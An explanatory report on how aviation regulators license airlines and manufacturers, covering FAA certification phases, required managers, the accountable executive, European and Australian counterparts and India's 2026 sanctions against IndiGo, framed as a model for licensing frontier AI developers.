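# Accountable Executives and Mandated Safety Management Systems in Aviation Licensing, and What They Offer Frontier AI Regulation

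## What licences do airlines and aircraft manufacturers need, and who issues them?

Civil aviation regulators license companies as well as pilots and aircraft. A company that wants to carry paying passengers or build airliners must first satisfy a government authority that it can do so safely. The authority then issues a certificate, sets its terms and can revoke it. A company with a certificate is called a certificate holder. In the United States, the authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), part of the Department of Transportation.

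This licensing of organisations interests people who want governments to license frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A government that tests one model learns only about that model, and developers replace their models often. If the government licensed the company, it could examine the managers and safety procedures behind all the company's models, and withdraw the licence if those procedures failed.

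### International standards and national authorities

No international body licenses the world's airlines. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, writes standards that its 193 member states put into their own law. The standards are in annexes to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, the 1944 treaty that international flying is based on. Annex 6 covers the operation of aircraft, Annex 8 their airworthiness and Annex 19 safety management. ICAO's 36-member Council adopts each annex and amendment and sets a later date from which it applies. It adopted the latest amendment to Annex 19 in June 2025, and the changes apply from 26 November 2026.

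An annex does not bind a company until a state legislates, which can take years. The first edition of Annex 19, which applied from November 2013, extended the duty to run a safety management system (SMS) to aircraft manufacturers. An SMS is a formal, company-wide set of procedures for finding hazards and controlling risk. American manufacturers had no general legal duty to run one until the FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024) took effect in May 2024, ten and a half years later. The FAA noted in that rule that New Zealand, Japan and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had already set such requirements for designers and manufacturers.

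A state may also keep a rule that departs from the standard, but it should then file a "difference" with ICAO. The FAA's *Parts 121 and 135 Certification* (2018), a guide for applicants, contains an example. American rules generally excuse an operator with one pilot from having manuals, a training programme and most of the usual managers, but ICAO's standard requires all of these for international flights, whatever the operator's size. The FAA had filed no difference on this point, so it warned one-pilot operators that they would need to meet the standard to fly abroad.

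In the European Union, EASA certifies aircraft designs for all member states, while national authorities issue most airline licences under common EU rules.

### Four kinds of certificate

An ordinary airline flight requires four separate approvals. A type certificate is the regulator's approval of an aircraft, engine or propeller design, and it covers every copy of that design. A production certificate is the approval of a manufacturer's system for building an approved design. One company often holds both, but the holder of a type certificate can also license another firm to build the design. An airworthiness certificate is issued for a single aircraft that matches its approved design and is in a safe condition to fly. An airline needs an air operator certificate to carry passengers or cargo commercially.

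The approvals are separate because a factory can build a sound design badly, and an airline can neglect a well-built aircraft or fly it with an untrained crew.

The American rules on these licences are in Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Part 21 governs type, production and airworthiness certificates. The FAA's *Production Approval Procedures* (2025) sets out the narrower approvals that Part 21 also provides for firms that make only parts or equipment. Part 119 governs the air operator certificate, including who needs one, how to apply and which managers the company must have. The current text, *Certification* (2026) in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the code, divides this certificate into two types. An Air Carrier Certificate is for airlines that fly between states or abroad, or that carry mail, and an Operating Certificate is for those that stay within one state.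 Part 119 does not cover flying lessons, crop dusting or sightseeing in hot-air balloons, among other activities.

Once an airline has its certificate, it must follow the operating rules in Part 121 or Part 135, depending on the aircraft and whether the flight is scheduled. According to the FAA's guide, scheduled passenger flights come under Part 121 if the aeroplane is a jet, has more than nine passenger seats or can carry more than 7,500 pounds of payload. Part 135 covers scheduled flights in smaller propeller aeroplanes and in helicopters, as well as charter flights in aeroplanes with up to 30 seats and a payload of up to 7,500 pounds. Larger charter aircraft fall under Part 121. The big airlines are therefore all Part 121 operators, while Part 135 covers commuter lines, air taxis and many charter firms. A company that serves the public under both parts holds a single certificate.

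### How a new airline gets its certificate

Suppose a new company, Larkfield Air, wants to run scheduled flights between American cities with 150-seat jets. It needs an Air Carrier Certificate and authority to operate under Part 121, and it may not fly or advertise the routes until it has both. It also needs "economic authority" from the Department of Transportation, a separate finding that the company is fit, willing and able to run an air service.

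The FAA's *Introduction to Certification* divides the process into five phases with three gates, and Larkfield cannot pass a gate until it has finished everything the gate requires.

In **Phase 1, pre-application**, Larkfield sends the FAA a form stating what it intends to do. The FAA lets the project go forward only if it has enough inspectors free to handle it. According to the FAA's *Completing the Pre-Application Checklist*, the company must send a formal application letter at least 60 days before the date it wants for its application meeting. The FAA first looks at people at this stage, because the application letter comes with the names of the managers whom Part 119 requires and a letter designating the accountable executive, the one person who answers for the safety of the whole operation. At least 30 days before the meeting, Larkfield must also hand over its company manuals, an account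 of how it complies with each relevant part of the rules, its outsourcing contracts and its aircraft leases.

In **phase 2, formal application**, a team of FAA inspectors reviews the package and meets the company. Larkfield's managers must show at the meeting that they know how their airline's systems work, even if a consultant has written them a good manual. The phase ends when the team accepts the package as fit to assess, but the FAA has not yet approved its contents.

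Part 119 requires an airline to apply at least 90 days before its first intended flight. Up to 60 days could pass before the meeting, so an airline that applied at the deadline would have a month left for the remaining steps.

**Phase 3, design assessment.** Inspectors use standard lists of questions to decide whether each process, as written in the manuals, would meet the rules. The FAA's *Completing the Certification Process*, last updated in June 2024, tells applicants that the agency checks whether the company has policies and procedures for managing hazards. It does not expect an absence of hazards, which would be impractical in aviation. The safety management system has its own list, and the FAA accepts the design only if every answer is yes. From then on, Larkfield must use the system's risk procedure on its own certification project, handling any problem in the remaining phases as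 it would have to in service.

In **phase 4, performance assessment**, the FAA moves from reviewing documents to assessing how the company operates. The accountable executive confirms that the company is ready by running an internal audit, and Larkfield sends the results to the FAA. Inspectors check that each aircraft conforms to its type design, which connects the airline's certificates to the manufacturer's. They run tabletop exercises with the company and, where the rules require it, watch its staff evacuate an aircraft or rehearse a ditching. They also review the safety management system again, this time in use.

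Larkfield then carries out proving tests, flying its planned operation without paying passengers under the same operating and maintenance rules as a fully certificated airline. The FAA's *Phase 4 Gate Prior to Proving Flights Requirements* (2019) lists what must be in place before these flights, including an order from the Department of Transportation on economic authority, a completed check of the aircraft, approved fatigue programmes and draft operations specifications.

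**Phase 5, administrative functions.** Once Larkfield has corrected every significant fault, the FAA issues the certificate and the operations specifications. The certificate gives only the airline's name, its main base, a number, a date and the responsible FAA office. The operations specifications contain the working terms of the licence. For an airline like Larkfield, they list every aircraft by registration and serial number, the airports it may use, the routes and areas it may serve, and the time limits for overhauls and inspections. Larkfield may not use an aircraft or airport that is not listed.

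The law limits the FAA's discretion to refuse a certificate at the end of this process. Under the statute, which the FAA quotes, the agency's head, the Administrator, "shall issue" a certificate on finding, after investigation, that the applicant is properly equipped and able to operate safely. Part 135 applicants also go through five phases, according to the FAA's *14 CFR Part 135 Certification Process*.

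It is less clear what the certificate implies about the safety management system. The FAA's guide to the later phases says that issuing the certificate signifies acceptance of the system. The rule, in the eCFR's *Safety Management Systems* (2025), requires a new Part 121 airline to develop and implement a system that meets the standard, but contains no separate step at which the FAA accepts it. The FAA's instructions to its inspectors, *SMS Implementation for 14 CFR Parts 121 and 135 Certificate Holders* (2026), similarly require an applicant to have the system in place as part of certification. Either way, inspectors judge the system on its design and a short demonstration before the airline carries any paying passengers, and assess whether it works in ordinary service in later inspections.

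### Keeping and losing a certificate

Larkfield's certificate has no expiry date. Under Part 119, it lasts until the company surrenders it or the FAA suspends, revokes or otherwise terminates it. Keeping it depends on continued compliance, which the FAA may check by inspecting the airline at any time and place. The FAA can suspend the certificate solely because the airline fails to produce a required record on request. An airline that stops its scheduled flights for more than 30 days must give the FAA five days' notice before resuming them and be available during those days for a full re-examination.

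The milder of the FAA's two options is to amend an airline's operations specifications, for instance by removing an aircraft or restricting a route, while the airline keeps flying everything else. The FAA must give written notice and at least seven days for comment, and the change normally takes effect at least 30 days after the airline is notified of the decision. The airline can ask a senior FAA official to reconsider, which suspends the change in the meantime. In an emergency, the FAA can skip these steps and make the amendment effective on the day the airline receives it.

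The heavier measure is an order against the certificate itself. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, the Administrator may amend, modify, suspend or revoke a certificate after a reinspection or other investigation, if safety and the public interest require it. Suspension withdraws the certificate temporarily, while revocation ends it. Except in an emergency, the holder is first told the reasons and given a chance to respond. The procedure in the eCFR's *Certificate actions appealable to the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026) allows 15 days for that response.

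The holder can then appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents and is independent of the FAA. The Board does not have to adopt the FAA's findings of fact, and it may reverse the order or reduce it to a fine. After that, the courts can review the case.

An ordinary appeal puts the order on hold, so an airline facing revocation can keep flying while the Board considers its case. If the FAA declares an emergency, the order takes effect at once. The holder must then surrender its certificate and has 10 days to appeal, according to the NTSB's *How to file Emergency Appeals*. It can separately dispute the emergency within 48 hours. The Board must decide that question within five days of the request and the whole appeal within 60 days. An airline with aircraft leases and salaries to pay could go out of business after 60 days on the ground,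 even if it wins, so the emergency power gives the system much of its force.

The FAA may also refuse a certificate to a new company if one of its key managers or controlling owners held a similar position at a company whose certificate was revoked, and materially contributed to the revocation. Those responsible therefore cannot reliably avoid the effects of a revocation by closing one airline and opening another under a new name.

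The U.S. Code applies the same powers to type, production and airworthiness certificates, and lets the FAA reinspect the holder of a production certificate at any time. An order can apply to a design, a factory's system for building it, a single aircraft or the airline that flies it.

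## Which managers must the regulator accept before an airline may fly?

Larkfield Air, the invented airline of the previous section, had to name its managers when it applied for a certificate. Regulators and airlines use the term "post-holders" for managers in positions that the rules require. The FAA checks the post-holders' qualifications before it issues the certificate, so an unqualified chief pilot can hold up the application. Once the airline is flying, the FAA has less control, because the company can replace a post-holder and tell the FAA afterwards.

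### The required posts

A Part 121 airline must have qualified people working full-time in five positions, according to the eCFR's *Management personnel required for operations conducted under part 121 of this chapter* (August 2026 text). The director of operations runs the flying, and the chief pilot supervises the pilots. An airline that uses more than one category of aircraft, such as aeroplanes and helicopters, needs a chief pilot for each. The director of maintenance keeps the aircraft airworthy, and the chief inspector checks the maintenance work. The fifth position is director of safety. An airline may use other titles if the positions are equivalent.

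The smaller Part 135 operators need only a director of operations, a chief pilot and a director of maintenance, none of whom has to work full-time.

Post-holders must fully understand the safety standards, FAA regulations, company manual and operations specifications relevant to their jobs. The same duty covers anyone else "in a position to exercise control over operations", so it could apply to an owner or chief executive who gives orders about flying.

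The FAA also requires a licence and a minimum amount of experience for most of the posts. The figures below come from the eCFR text of Part 119 in July 2026. "Captain" is used here for the legal term "pilot in command", and an airline transport pilot certificate is the highest grade of American pilot licence.

| Post | Part 121, using large aircraft | Part 135 |
|---|---|---|
| Director of operations | Airline transport pilot certificate; 3 of the last 6 years in a management job with control over flights in large aircraft; and 3 years as captain of large aircraft, within the last 6 years for a first appointment | Airline transport pilot certificate if any of the operator's captains need one, otherwise a commercial pilot certificate; and either 3 of the last 6 years in a management job with control over flights or 3 years as captain, within the last 6 years for a first appointment |
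| Chief pilot | Airline transport pilot certificate; 3 years as captain of large aircraft of the same category, within the last 6 years for a first appointment | Same licence rule as above; 3 years as captain, within the last 6 years for a first appointment; qualified to captain at least one of the operator's aircraft |
| Director of maintenance | Mechanic certificate for airframes and engines; 3 of the last 6 years maintaining large aircraft or working at a certified repair station; 1 year as a supervisor; 1 year in a job responsible for returning aircraft to service | Same certificate; 3 of the last 6 years maintaining aircraft, or repairing them at a certified repair station with 1 year approving their return to service |
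| Chief inspector | Same certificate, held for at least 3 years; 3 years maintaining different types of large aircraft, including 1 as an inspector; 1 year as a supervisor | Not required |
| Director of safety | No set licence or years | Not required |

These requirements exclude some very experienced people. A first-time director of operations at a jet airline needs three years of management and three years as captain, all within the past six years. A captain with 20 years of flying and no management job does not qualify. Neither does a manager who stopped flying four years ago, because at most two of the past six years could count as time as captain. A chief pilot who still flies as captain could meet both requirements. The Part 135 rule is easier to satisfy, since either kind of experience is enough.

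The director of safety is the only one of the five required managers for whom Part 119 sets no licence requirement or minimum years of experience. The director must still be qualified "through training, experience, and expertise". This flexibility is defensible because good safety managers may come from flying, engineering or accident investigation, but it gives an inspector few grounds for rejecting a weak candidate.

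### Exceptions and vacancies

The FAA can relax these requirements in two ways. It can approve fewer or different posts if the airline shows that it can still operate "with the highest degree of safety", given its type of flying, its fleet and the area it serves. It can also grant a deviation, which is permission to appoint someone who lacks the required experience but has comparable experience and can do the job. The head of the FAA's air transportation or aircraft maintenance division decides whether to grant it, taking into account the size of the operation. The FAA can withdraw the deviation at any time.

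The FAA can grant a manager a deviation only from the experience requirements. *Management Vacancies Under Sections 119.65 and 119.69* (2012), an FAA notice to its inspectors, rules out deviations for people without the required pilot or mechanic certificates.

An airline must name its post-holders in its manual and tell the FAA within 10 days of any change or vacancy. Part 119 sets no limit on how long a post may stay empty. The FAA tried to fill this gap with a 2012 notice that allowed a vacancy to last for a "reasonable" time, which it put at 10 to 60 days based on industry practice at the time. An airline that could not fill the post within 10 days had to explain why it was vacant. The notice expired in May 2013, and the FAA said it would move the contents into its permanent handbook for inspectors.

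### A manager's past record

The qualification rules test competence. Part 119 deals with character mainly by letting the FAA refuse a certificate, as mentioned in the previous section, when a key manager or owner helped to cause the revocation of another company's certificate. The FAA can do this even while that revocation is still in progress. It may also refuse a company that has had its own certificate revoked.

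The rule on individuals applies only if the FAA connects the person to the causes of the revocation, so it does not cover a chief pilot who worked at the airline but did not contribute to those causes. Fines and suspensions do not count, and neither does a certificate that the company surrendered before the FAA began to revoke it.

It also applies only when a company is seeking a certificate. Part 119 has no similar bar on replacement managers, so an established airline could appoint a director of operations whose record might have led the FAA to reject a new company's application. The FAA could still object that the person was not qualified, or increase its inspections, but it would have to rely on other rules.

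### Nominated persons in Europe

The European rules also start with the top executive, the accountable manager. The operator must then nominate one or more people who are responsible for keeping it in compliance and who answer to that manager. *ORO.GEN.210 Personnel requirements*, published by the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), contains the same provision in the United Kingdom's own rules.

A second rule, ORO.AOC.135, requires an airline to nominate people for flight operations, crew training, ground operations and continuing airworthiness (keeping the aircraft fit to fly), but not for safety. EASA's *FAQ n.19140* (2014) explains that the binding rules do not require a safety manager, and that appointing one is a way to meet a broader duty.

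The qualifications for these posts are looser than the American ones. EASA recommends five years of relevant work, at least two of them in a suitable aviation job, along with management experience and knowledge of the rules. The head of flight operations should hold, or have held, a pilot's licence suited to the airline's type of flying. If that licence has lapsed, the deputy should have a valid one. EASA sets no minimum time as captain.

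These figures are also advice, whereas the American ones are law. According to EASA's *Executive Director Decision 2017/007/R* (2017), such guidance is non-binding and helps to explain the rules. A national authority can therefore accept someone with comparable experience without a formal exemption. One person may also hold several posts if the airline is small enough. In the smallest case EASA allows, the accountable manager fills all of them and an independent person carries out the audits.

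When an airline first applies for its licence, the authority looks at the nominees' histories as well as their qualifications. In an amendment to *AMC/GM to Annex II (Part-ARO)*, its guidance for national authorities, EASA called for a careful review of qualifications that takes account of each nominee's previous experience and "known record". This could cover conduct that never led to a revocation, although the passage does not define a bad record. North Macedonia follows the same European rules, and its CAA's *Nominated persons qualification review Checklist* (2026) has one column for the operator's own assessment and another for the authority's.

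After certification, the authority no longer has to approve each appointment. EASA explained in 2014 that the rules had dropped the idea of "accepting" nominated persons and now divide changes into those that need prior approval and those that do not. Changes in the scope of the certificate and in some parts of the management system still need prior approval, as the UK CAA's *ORO.GEN.130 Changes related to an AOC holder* sets out. EASA's 2017 decision did not require prior approval for a change of nominated person, but asked airlines to report it at least 20 days in advance. The UK CAA's *AMC1 ORO.GEN.130 Changes related to an AOC holder* sets the same notice period and also applies it to safety managers.

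A European authority hears of a planned replacement before it happens, while the FAA may hear of it up to 10 days afterward. Neither has to consent first, unless the airline needs an FAA deviation.

### Australia's fit-and-proper test and the American finding of fitness

Australia's Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA) tests character more directly. Under Part 119 of the Civil Aviation Safety Regulations, an airline's "key personnel" include its chief executive, head of flying operations and safety manager. Before CASA issues a certificate, it must be satisfied that each of them is a "fit and proper person" for the post and has the necessary qualifications. Later changes of key personnel generally need its approval too.

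A test like this lets a regulator act on a pattern of rule-breaking even if no company lost its licence over it. However, candidates cannot easily predict the result, and they are more likely to dispute an inspector's judgement of their attitude to the rules than a documented revocation.

The United States has a broader test of its own, which the Department of Transportation applies to the company as a whole. A new airline must be found "fit, willing and able" before it may fly, and Larkfield needed this finding for its economic authority. The Department considers whether the company has the managerial skill to run the service and enough money to start without undue risk to consumers, and whether it is likely to obey the law. An airline that plans a substantial change in its management, ownership or operations must send the Department updated information.

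An airline that is short of cash may be tempted to cut maintenance or training. For airlines that fly within a single state, the FAA can make the financial check itself. A company that wants to run jets on such routes must submit a balance sheet, a six-month forecast and an estimate of the cash it will need. It must also name every shareholder with 5 per cent or more of the voting stock. The FAA may refuse the certificate if it finds that the company's finances would prevent it from operating safely.

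### Replacing a director of operations

Suppose Larkfield's director of operations resigns a year after the airline starts flying. The company wants to promote its chief pilot, who has never been a director of operations. She has spent four years in management jobs with control over jet flights, and has flown as a captain throughout.

Under the American rules, Larkfield can appoint her at once, because she has the right licence and her four years satisfy both three-year requirements. It must tell the FAA within 10 days, and the 2012 notice suggested attaching a résumé to show that she meets the requirements. Larkfield must also put her name in the manual. If she had only two years in management, Larkfield would have to ask the FAA for a deviation before appointing her.

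Her promotion leaves the chief pilot's post empty, so the airline must report that vacancy too and find another qualified captain. The FAA does not formally approve either appointment, but it can inspect the airline at any time and act if it finds her unqualified.

If Larkfield were a European airline, it would start the process earlier. *Nomination of Management Personnel* (2022) describes the procedure of Switzerland's regulator, the Federal Office of Civil Aviation (FOCA). The airline sets its own criteria for the post, covering leadership and social skills as well as the legal requirements, and assesses the candidate against them. It then notifies FOCA at least 20 days before she starts. The airline must provide her CV and explain why she is suitable, who assessed her and how. She may fall short of the airline's own criteria if she meets the legal requirements and the airline submits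 a plan to close the gaps.

FOCA aims to acknowledge the notice within 10 working days, and may ask for more evidence or interview the nominee. If she lacks the qualifications, or the airline did not follow its own selection process, FOCA can reject the nomination by raising a "finding", a formal record of non-compliance that the airline must deal with. The rules for replacing the accountable manager are stricter, because FOCA must approve the new person and interviews every candidate.

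Sweden's transport agency routinely interviews candidates for head of flight operations. Under the procedure in Transportstyrelsen's *AMC1 ORO.AOC.135(a) Personnel requirements*, the accountable manager submits the nomination and an evaluation of the candidate at least 20 days before the change. Officials check that the papers are complete and that the candidate meets the formal requirements, then hold the interview, which the accountable manager may attend. If the interview reveals shortcomings, the agency sends the accountable manager a report on the airline's failure to handle the change properly.

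In both countries the regulator treats a poor nomination as a fault in the company's management, so the airline has a reason to screen candidates carefully. The American rules leave less to judgement, because an airline and an inspector who read the same résumé should usually agree on whether it shows three years of command.

### What acceptance can and cannot establish

Regulators can check the facts of a candidate's career with some confidence. At first certification, the FAA uses its *Required Management Personnel Qualification Summary Forms and Quality Audit Forms* to request each post-holder's résumé, and it confirms the minimum experience from résumés and references. Candidates who only just meet the minimum should give their work history in months and years. Licences and past revocations are also on record. An interview can add some evidence of whether the candidate understands the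 airline's procedures and can correct faults, both of which the Swedish agency lists among the abilities a head of flight operations should have.

Years of experience, however, are an indirect measure of ability. Someone can meet the numerical rule with three years as a captain and still be a poor manager.

It is hard to tell from refusals how much this screening achieves, because a low number could reflect either effective screening or a regulator that accepts nearly everyone. Published minimums lead airlines to drop unqualified candidates before a regulator sees them, and a company may withdraw a name when an inspector expresses doubts. In Switzerland, the regulator issues a rejection as a finding against the company, so a count of rejected individuals could miss it.

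Regulators also learn little from checks on a candidate's past about whether she will resist commercial pressure once in the job. A director of operations may have to cancel profitable flights because crews are tired, yet the airline pays her salary and can dismiss her. European nominated persons answer to the accountable manager, who also has to ensure that the airline can pay for its activities. Part 121 requires full-time managers, and EASA advises that one person should not normally serve two airlines. These measures help give managers enough time for the work but do not protect those who resist commercial pressure.

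EASA addresses one conflict of interest. When an airline hires an outside company to manage the airworthiness of its aircraft, EASA advises that the person who supervises the contract should not be an employee of that company. If the airline and the contractor belong to the same business group, the supervisor is expected under EASA's guidance "to apply critical thinking, to be impartial" and to avoid complacency, qualities that a regulator cannot confirm from a résumé.

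The American rules also protect inspectors' independence. An inspector who was directly responsible for inspecting an airline may not represent it before the FAA for two years after leaving the agency, though the airline can still hire the inspector for other work.

The notification duty gives the FAA a chance to detect when a manager leaves under pressure, but Part 119 does not require the airline to give a reason for the departure. If Larkfield dismissed its director of safety for objecting to a new schedule and had a replacement ready, its notice to the FAA could look the same as one reporting a retirement.

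## Who is the accountable executive, and what does that person answer for?

An American airline must name one person who has the power to make its flying safer and who answers for the result. Larkfield Air, the fictional airline from the earlier sections, named this accountable executive when it first applied to the FAA. Unlike a chief pilot or a director of maintenance, the accountable executive needs no licence and no set number of years in aviation. The FAA instead looks at the person's power inside the company, including power over money and staff.

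### Four tests of authority

The role comes from section 5.25 of Part 5, the FAA's rule on safety management systems. A company that must have such a system has to identify an accountable executive who, "irrespective of other functions", passes four tests. That person must:

- be the final authority over the operations that the company may conduct under its certificate;
- control the money those operations need;
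- control the staff they need; and
- keep ultimate responsibility for how safely the company carries them out.

One person has to pass all four tests, so Larkfield could not name its finance director for its finances and its director of operations for its flight operations. The job title does not matter. A chief executive, an owner or the president of a subsidiary could qualify, and the person may hold other jobs. The tests apply only to work that the certificate covers, so if Larkfield also owned hotels, someone else could run them.

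The requirement to name a single executive dates from the FAA's *Safety Management Systems for Domestic, Flag, and Supplemental Operations Certificate Holders* (2015), which covered only Part 121 airlines. The FAA has since extended it to the smaller Part 135 operators, and those already flying before 28 May 2024 have until 28 May 2027 to comply. Even an air taxi firm whose one pilot does all the work must have an accountable executive, normally that pilot. Part 5 exempts such a firm from duties that make no sense for one person, such as communicating the safety policy to staff.

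### What the executive has to do

Section 5.25 gives the accountable executive five duties. The executive must ensure that the safety management system is in place and working in every relevant part of the company. The executive must also develop and sign the safety policy, communicate it to staff, and review it regularly. The fifth duty is to review the company's safety performance regularly and direct the action needed to correct poor performance.

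The accountable executive signs the company's safety policy, which must set out its safety objectives, how employees should report hazards, and which behaviour can lead to discipline. The policy must include a code of ethics that applies to officers as well as junior staff and makes safety the company's highest priority. It must also state clearly that the company will provide the resources its safety management system requires.

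The rule also requires the executive to approve the company's emergency response plan, which covers who takes charge in an emergency, what each employee does and how the airline coordinates with other organisations. The company's assessments of its safety performance against its objectives must include reviews by the executive. The executive must designate enough managers to run the system day to day, and these managers must report to the executive regularly on how it is performing and what needs to improve. The company must train the executive for these duties.

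An executive could carry out several of these duties with little effort. Part 5 requires "regular" reviews without fixing an interval, so an executive who skimmed and signed a summary twice a year might formally comply. The duty to direct corrective action is harder to satisfy with so little effort. Suppose Larkfield's safety managers report that fatigue is causing pilots to make more errors on its late-night flights. The executive then has to act, probably by hiring more pilots or flying less.

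### Why the tests cover money and staff

Both of those remedies cost money, which is probably why the tests include control of money and staff. Part 5 does not give the reason, but an executive who could not spend or hire could not provide the resources promised in the safety policy. The tests also make it harder for a company to give the title to someone too junior to change anything.

Suppose an investment group buys Larkfield. The airline's chief operating officer still runs the flights and can cancel any of them. The group's finance committee now sets the airline's budget, and the group's head office must approve every new hire. Larkfield wants to keep the chief operating officer as its accountable executive, since she knows the airline best.

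She no longer qualifies as the accountable executive because she controls neither the money nor the staff. If the group wrote "ultimate responsibility for safety" into her contract, that would only make her answerable for problems she cannot fix.

| Candidate | Final authority over flights | Controls money | Controls staff | Qualifies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief operating officer, under the new arrangement | Yes, unless the group can overrule her | No | No | No |
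| Group finance director | No | Yes, if the committee lets him decide | No | No |
| Group chief executive | Yes, if he can overrule the chief operating officer | Yes, if he can overrule the committee | Yes | Yes, if he also takes on ultimate responsibility |
| Chief operating officer, once the group gives her a budget and the power to hire | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Naming the group's chief executive would satisfy the rule, but he might oversee a dozen other businesses and know little about flying, so he would depend heavily on the managers he designated. The group would probably do better to give the chief operating officer her own budget and let her hire, so that her authority matches the title.

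Part 5 does not define "control", so the example leaves open how much is enough. If it meant that nobody could refuse the executive's request for money, hardly anyone except a sole owner would qualify, since even a powerful chief executive usually needs the board to approve the annual budget. A more workable reading is that the executive can spend and hire within an approved budget without asking another manager, and can cut the flying programme if the budget will not support it safely. On this reading, final authority over operations protects the executive against an inadequate budget, since an airline that cannot afford enough crews for 100 flights a day can still fly 80.

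### The international and European versions

ICAO's version of the role is looser. The list of definitions in ICAO's *Annex 19 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2016) has no entry for "accountable executive". Instead, an appendix requires the company to identify the executive who is accountable, on its behalf, for implementing and maintaining an effective safety management system, but does not mention control of money or staff. ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025), which sets out the latest version, keeps this description.

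The annex is clearer than Part 5 about delegation. It uses "accountability" for an obligation that a person may not delegate, and "responsibilities" for tasks that others may take on. Larkfield's executive could have a safety manager run the hazard reports, but would still have to answer for whether the system worked. Part 5 reaches much the same result by requiring the executive to "retain" ultimate responsibility. But the American executive answers for more, because Part 5 covers the safety performance of the operations as well as the running of the system.

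The European rule on accountable managers, ORO.GEN.210, resembles the American one on money. It requires the accountable manager to have the authority to ensure that the operator can finance all its activities and carry them out as the rules require. It does not list control of staff as a separate test, although an airline can hardly operate its flights properly if the manager cannot get enough people.

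The rules differ more on whether a regulator must accept the accountable executive. Part 5 does not provide for FAA approval of the executive, but inspectors can question a new airline's letter of designation when they assess its safety management system. ICAO requires the state to accept an airline's system but does not require a separate decision on the executive. The Swiss and Australian regulators decide on the person separately, as described in the previous section.

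The accountable executive at an American airline has the most power over safety but faces fewer FAA checks than the chief pilot. The Department of Transportation's review of a new airline's managerial skill partly makes up for this, but it assesses the company, not the executive. If the FAA had to approve the executive, it could ask the airline for evidence of that person's spending and hiring powers, to check that the appointment is not in name only. It would not need to test flying experience.

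### The safety director, the board and managers who accept risk

The director of safety is the manager most easily confused with the accountable executive. An airline often chooses the director as one of the managers who run the safety management system on the executive's behalf. These managers coordinate the system, help staff identify hazards, check whether risk controls work, promote safety and report to the executive. They need not control money or staff outside their own department.

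Larkfield's director of safety could therefore warn that the winter schedule leaves too few reserve pilots, but the accountable executive would decide whether to change it. Part 5 does not require the executive to act on the warning or give reasons for rejecting it. ICAO's annex divides the work similarly, making a safety manager responsible for implementing and maintaining the system. The safety manager may also hold another job if this creates no conflict of interest.

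Many decisions about risk are too small or too urgent to go to the accountable executive. Section 5.23(b) of Part 5 requires the company to identify which levels of management may decide whether a safety risk is acceptable. Larkfield might let a duty manager accept minor risks, send moderate ones to the director of operations and reserve serious ones for the accountable executive. If the duty manager misjudged a risk, the executive would still be ultimately responsible, because the executive answers for the whole system, including who may accept which risks.

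Part 5 does not mention the board of directors, even though the board usually appoints the chief executive and approves the budget. This is a weakness in the design, because a board that pressed for higher profits could make the accountable executive's job much harder without breaching any duty of its own under Part 5. ICAO's annex goes slightly further by requiring senior management to be directly accountable for safety, but it does not single out directors either.

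### Company duties and personal liability

The accountable executive has "ultimate responsibility", but Part 5 applies to the companies that hold or apply for certificates. Although Section 5.25 lists tasks that the executive "must accomplish", Part 5 contains no penalty for an executive who neglects them. If Larkfield's executive never reviewed the safety policy, the FAA could find the airline noncompliant and act against its certificate. Whether anyone could also fine, sue or prosecute the executive would depend on other laws, which vary by country.

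The designation could still matter in court because it identifies who had the power to act, and the company's records may show what that person knew. Part 5 requires a company to keep the results of its safety monitoring for at least five years. After a crash, a prosecutor might compare the executive's signed promise of resources with a series of internal reports about staff shortages. Those reports would make it hard for the executive to claim ignorance.

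Under ICAO's annex, states must protect safety data they collect through voluntary reporting systems, and should extend the protection to mandatory ones. Authorities may not use protected data in disciplinary, civil, administrative or criminal proceedings against employees or organisations unless an exception applies. One exception covers facts that reasonably indicate gross negligence, wilful misconduct or criminal activity. Another applies when the authority decides that justice requires the release and that the benefits outweigh the harm to future reporting.

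A separate ICAO annex protects the records of official accident investigations. None of these provisions gives executives immunity. Prosecutors can still build a case from evidence outside the protected systems, such as budgets and emails, and the exception for gross negligence removes protection in the worst cases.

### IndiGo's accountable manager and chief executive

India's regulator, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation (DGCA), acted against both IndiGo, the country's largest airline, and its managers after mass flight cancellations. IndiGo was not ready for new rules that tightened the limits on pilots' working hours, and from 3 to 5 December 2025 it cancelled 2,507 flights and delayed 1,852, according to News On AIR's *DGCA imposes over Rs 22 crore fine on IndiGo Airlines* (2026). The disruption affected more than 300,000 passengers. There was no crash, but the rules IndiGo had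 failed to plan for were meant to keep tired pilots from flying.

A four-member inquiry committee blamed the airline's management. Hindustan Times' *IndiGo hit with record ₹22 crore fine for Dec chaos* reported that IndiGo had designed its rosters to maximise crew duty time and had left little margin for recovery, although the regulator had unveiled the rules more than two years before they took effect. The airline's pilot numbers had also fallen from 5,463 in March 2025 to about 5,085 by December, according to Gajara (2026) in *DGCA Slaps ₹22.2 Crore Fine Against IndiGo For December's Operational Crisis*.

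The DGCA announced its sanctions on 17 January 2026. IndiGo's operating company, InterGlobe Aviation, listed them the next day in a stock-exchange filing, *Disclosure under Regulation 30 of SEBI (Listing Obligations and Disclosure Requirements) Regulations* (2026). The DGCA fined the airline itself 222 million rupees and required it to provide a bank guarantee of 500 million rupees, which the regulator would release in stages as it verified reforms.

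The DGCA personally sanctioned six managers. It cautioned the chief executive, Pieter Elbers, for inadequate overall oversight of flight operations. It warned the accountable manager, who was the chief operating officer, for failing to assess how the winter schedule and the new duty rules would affect the airline. It also warned three managers below him, including the director of flight operations.

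The senior vice president in charge of the operations control centre received the heaviest personal sanction. The DGCA warned him and directed IndiGo to relieve him of his current operational duties and not give him any accountable position. Mint's *IndiGo flights chaos* (2026), citing a government lawyer's account after a Delhi High Court hearing, reported that the regulator had ordered his dismissal. The filing used the word "relieve", which would have left IndiGo free to employ him in another role.

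The DGCA treated the accountable manager's failure partly as the company's own offence. The Siasat Daily's *2025 IndiGo crisis* (2026) quoted the regulator's list of violations, which included the "failure of accountable management to ensure overall functioning, financing, and conduct of operations" to its standards. The airline had to pay a fine of 3 million rupees for that violation, while the accountable manager received a warning letter. Gajara reported that the letters to senior officials threatened harsher personal action, including possible suspension of licences, if such failures recurred.

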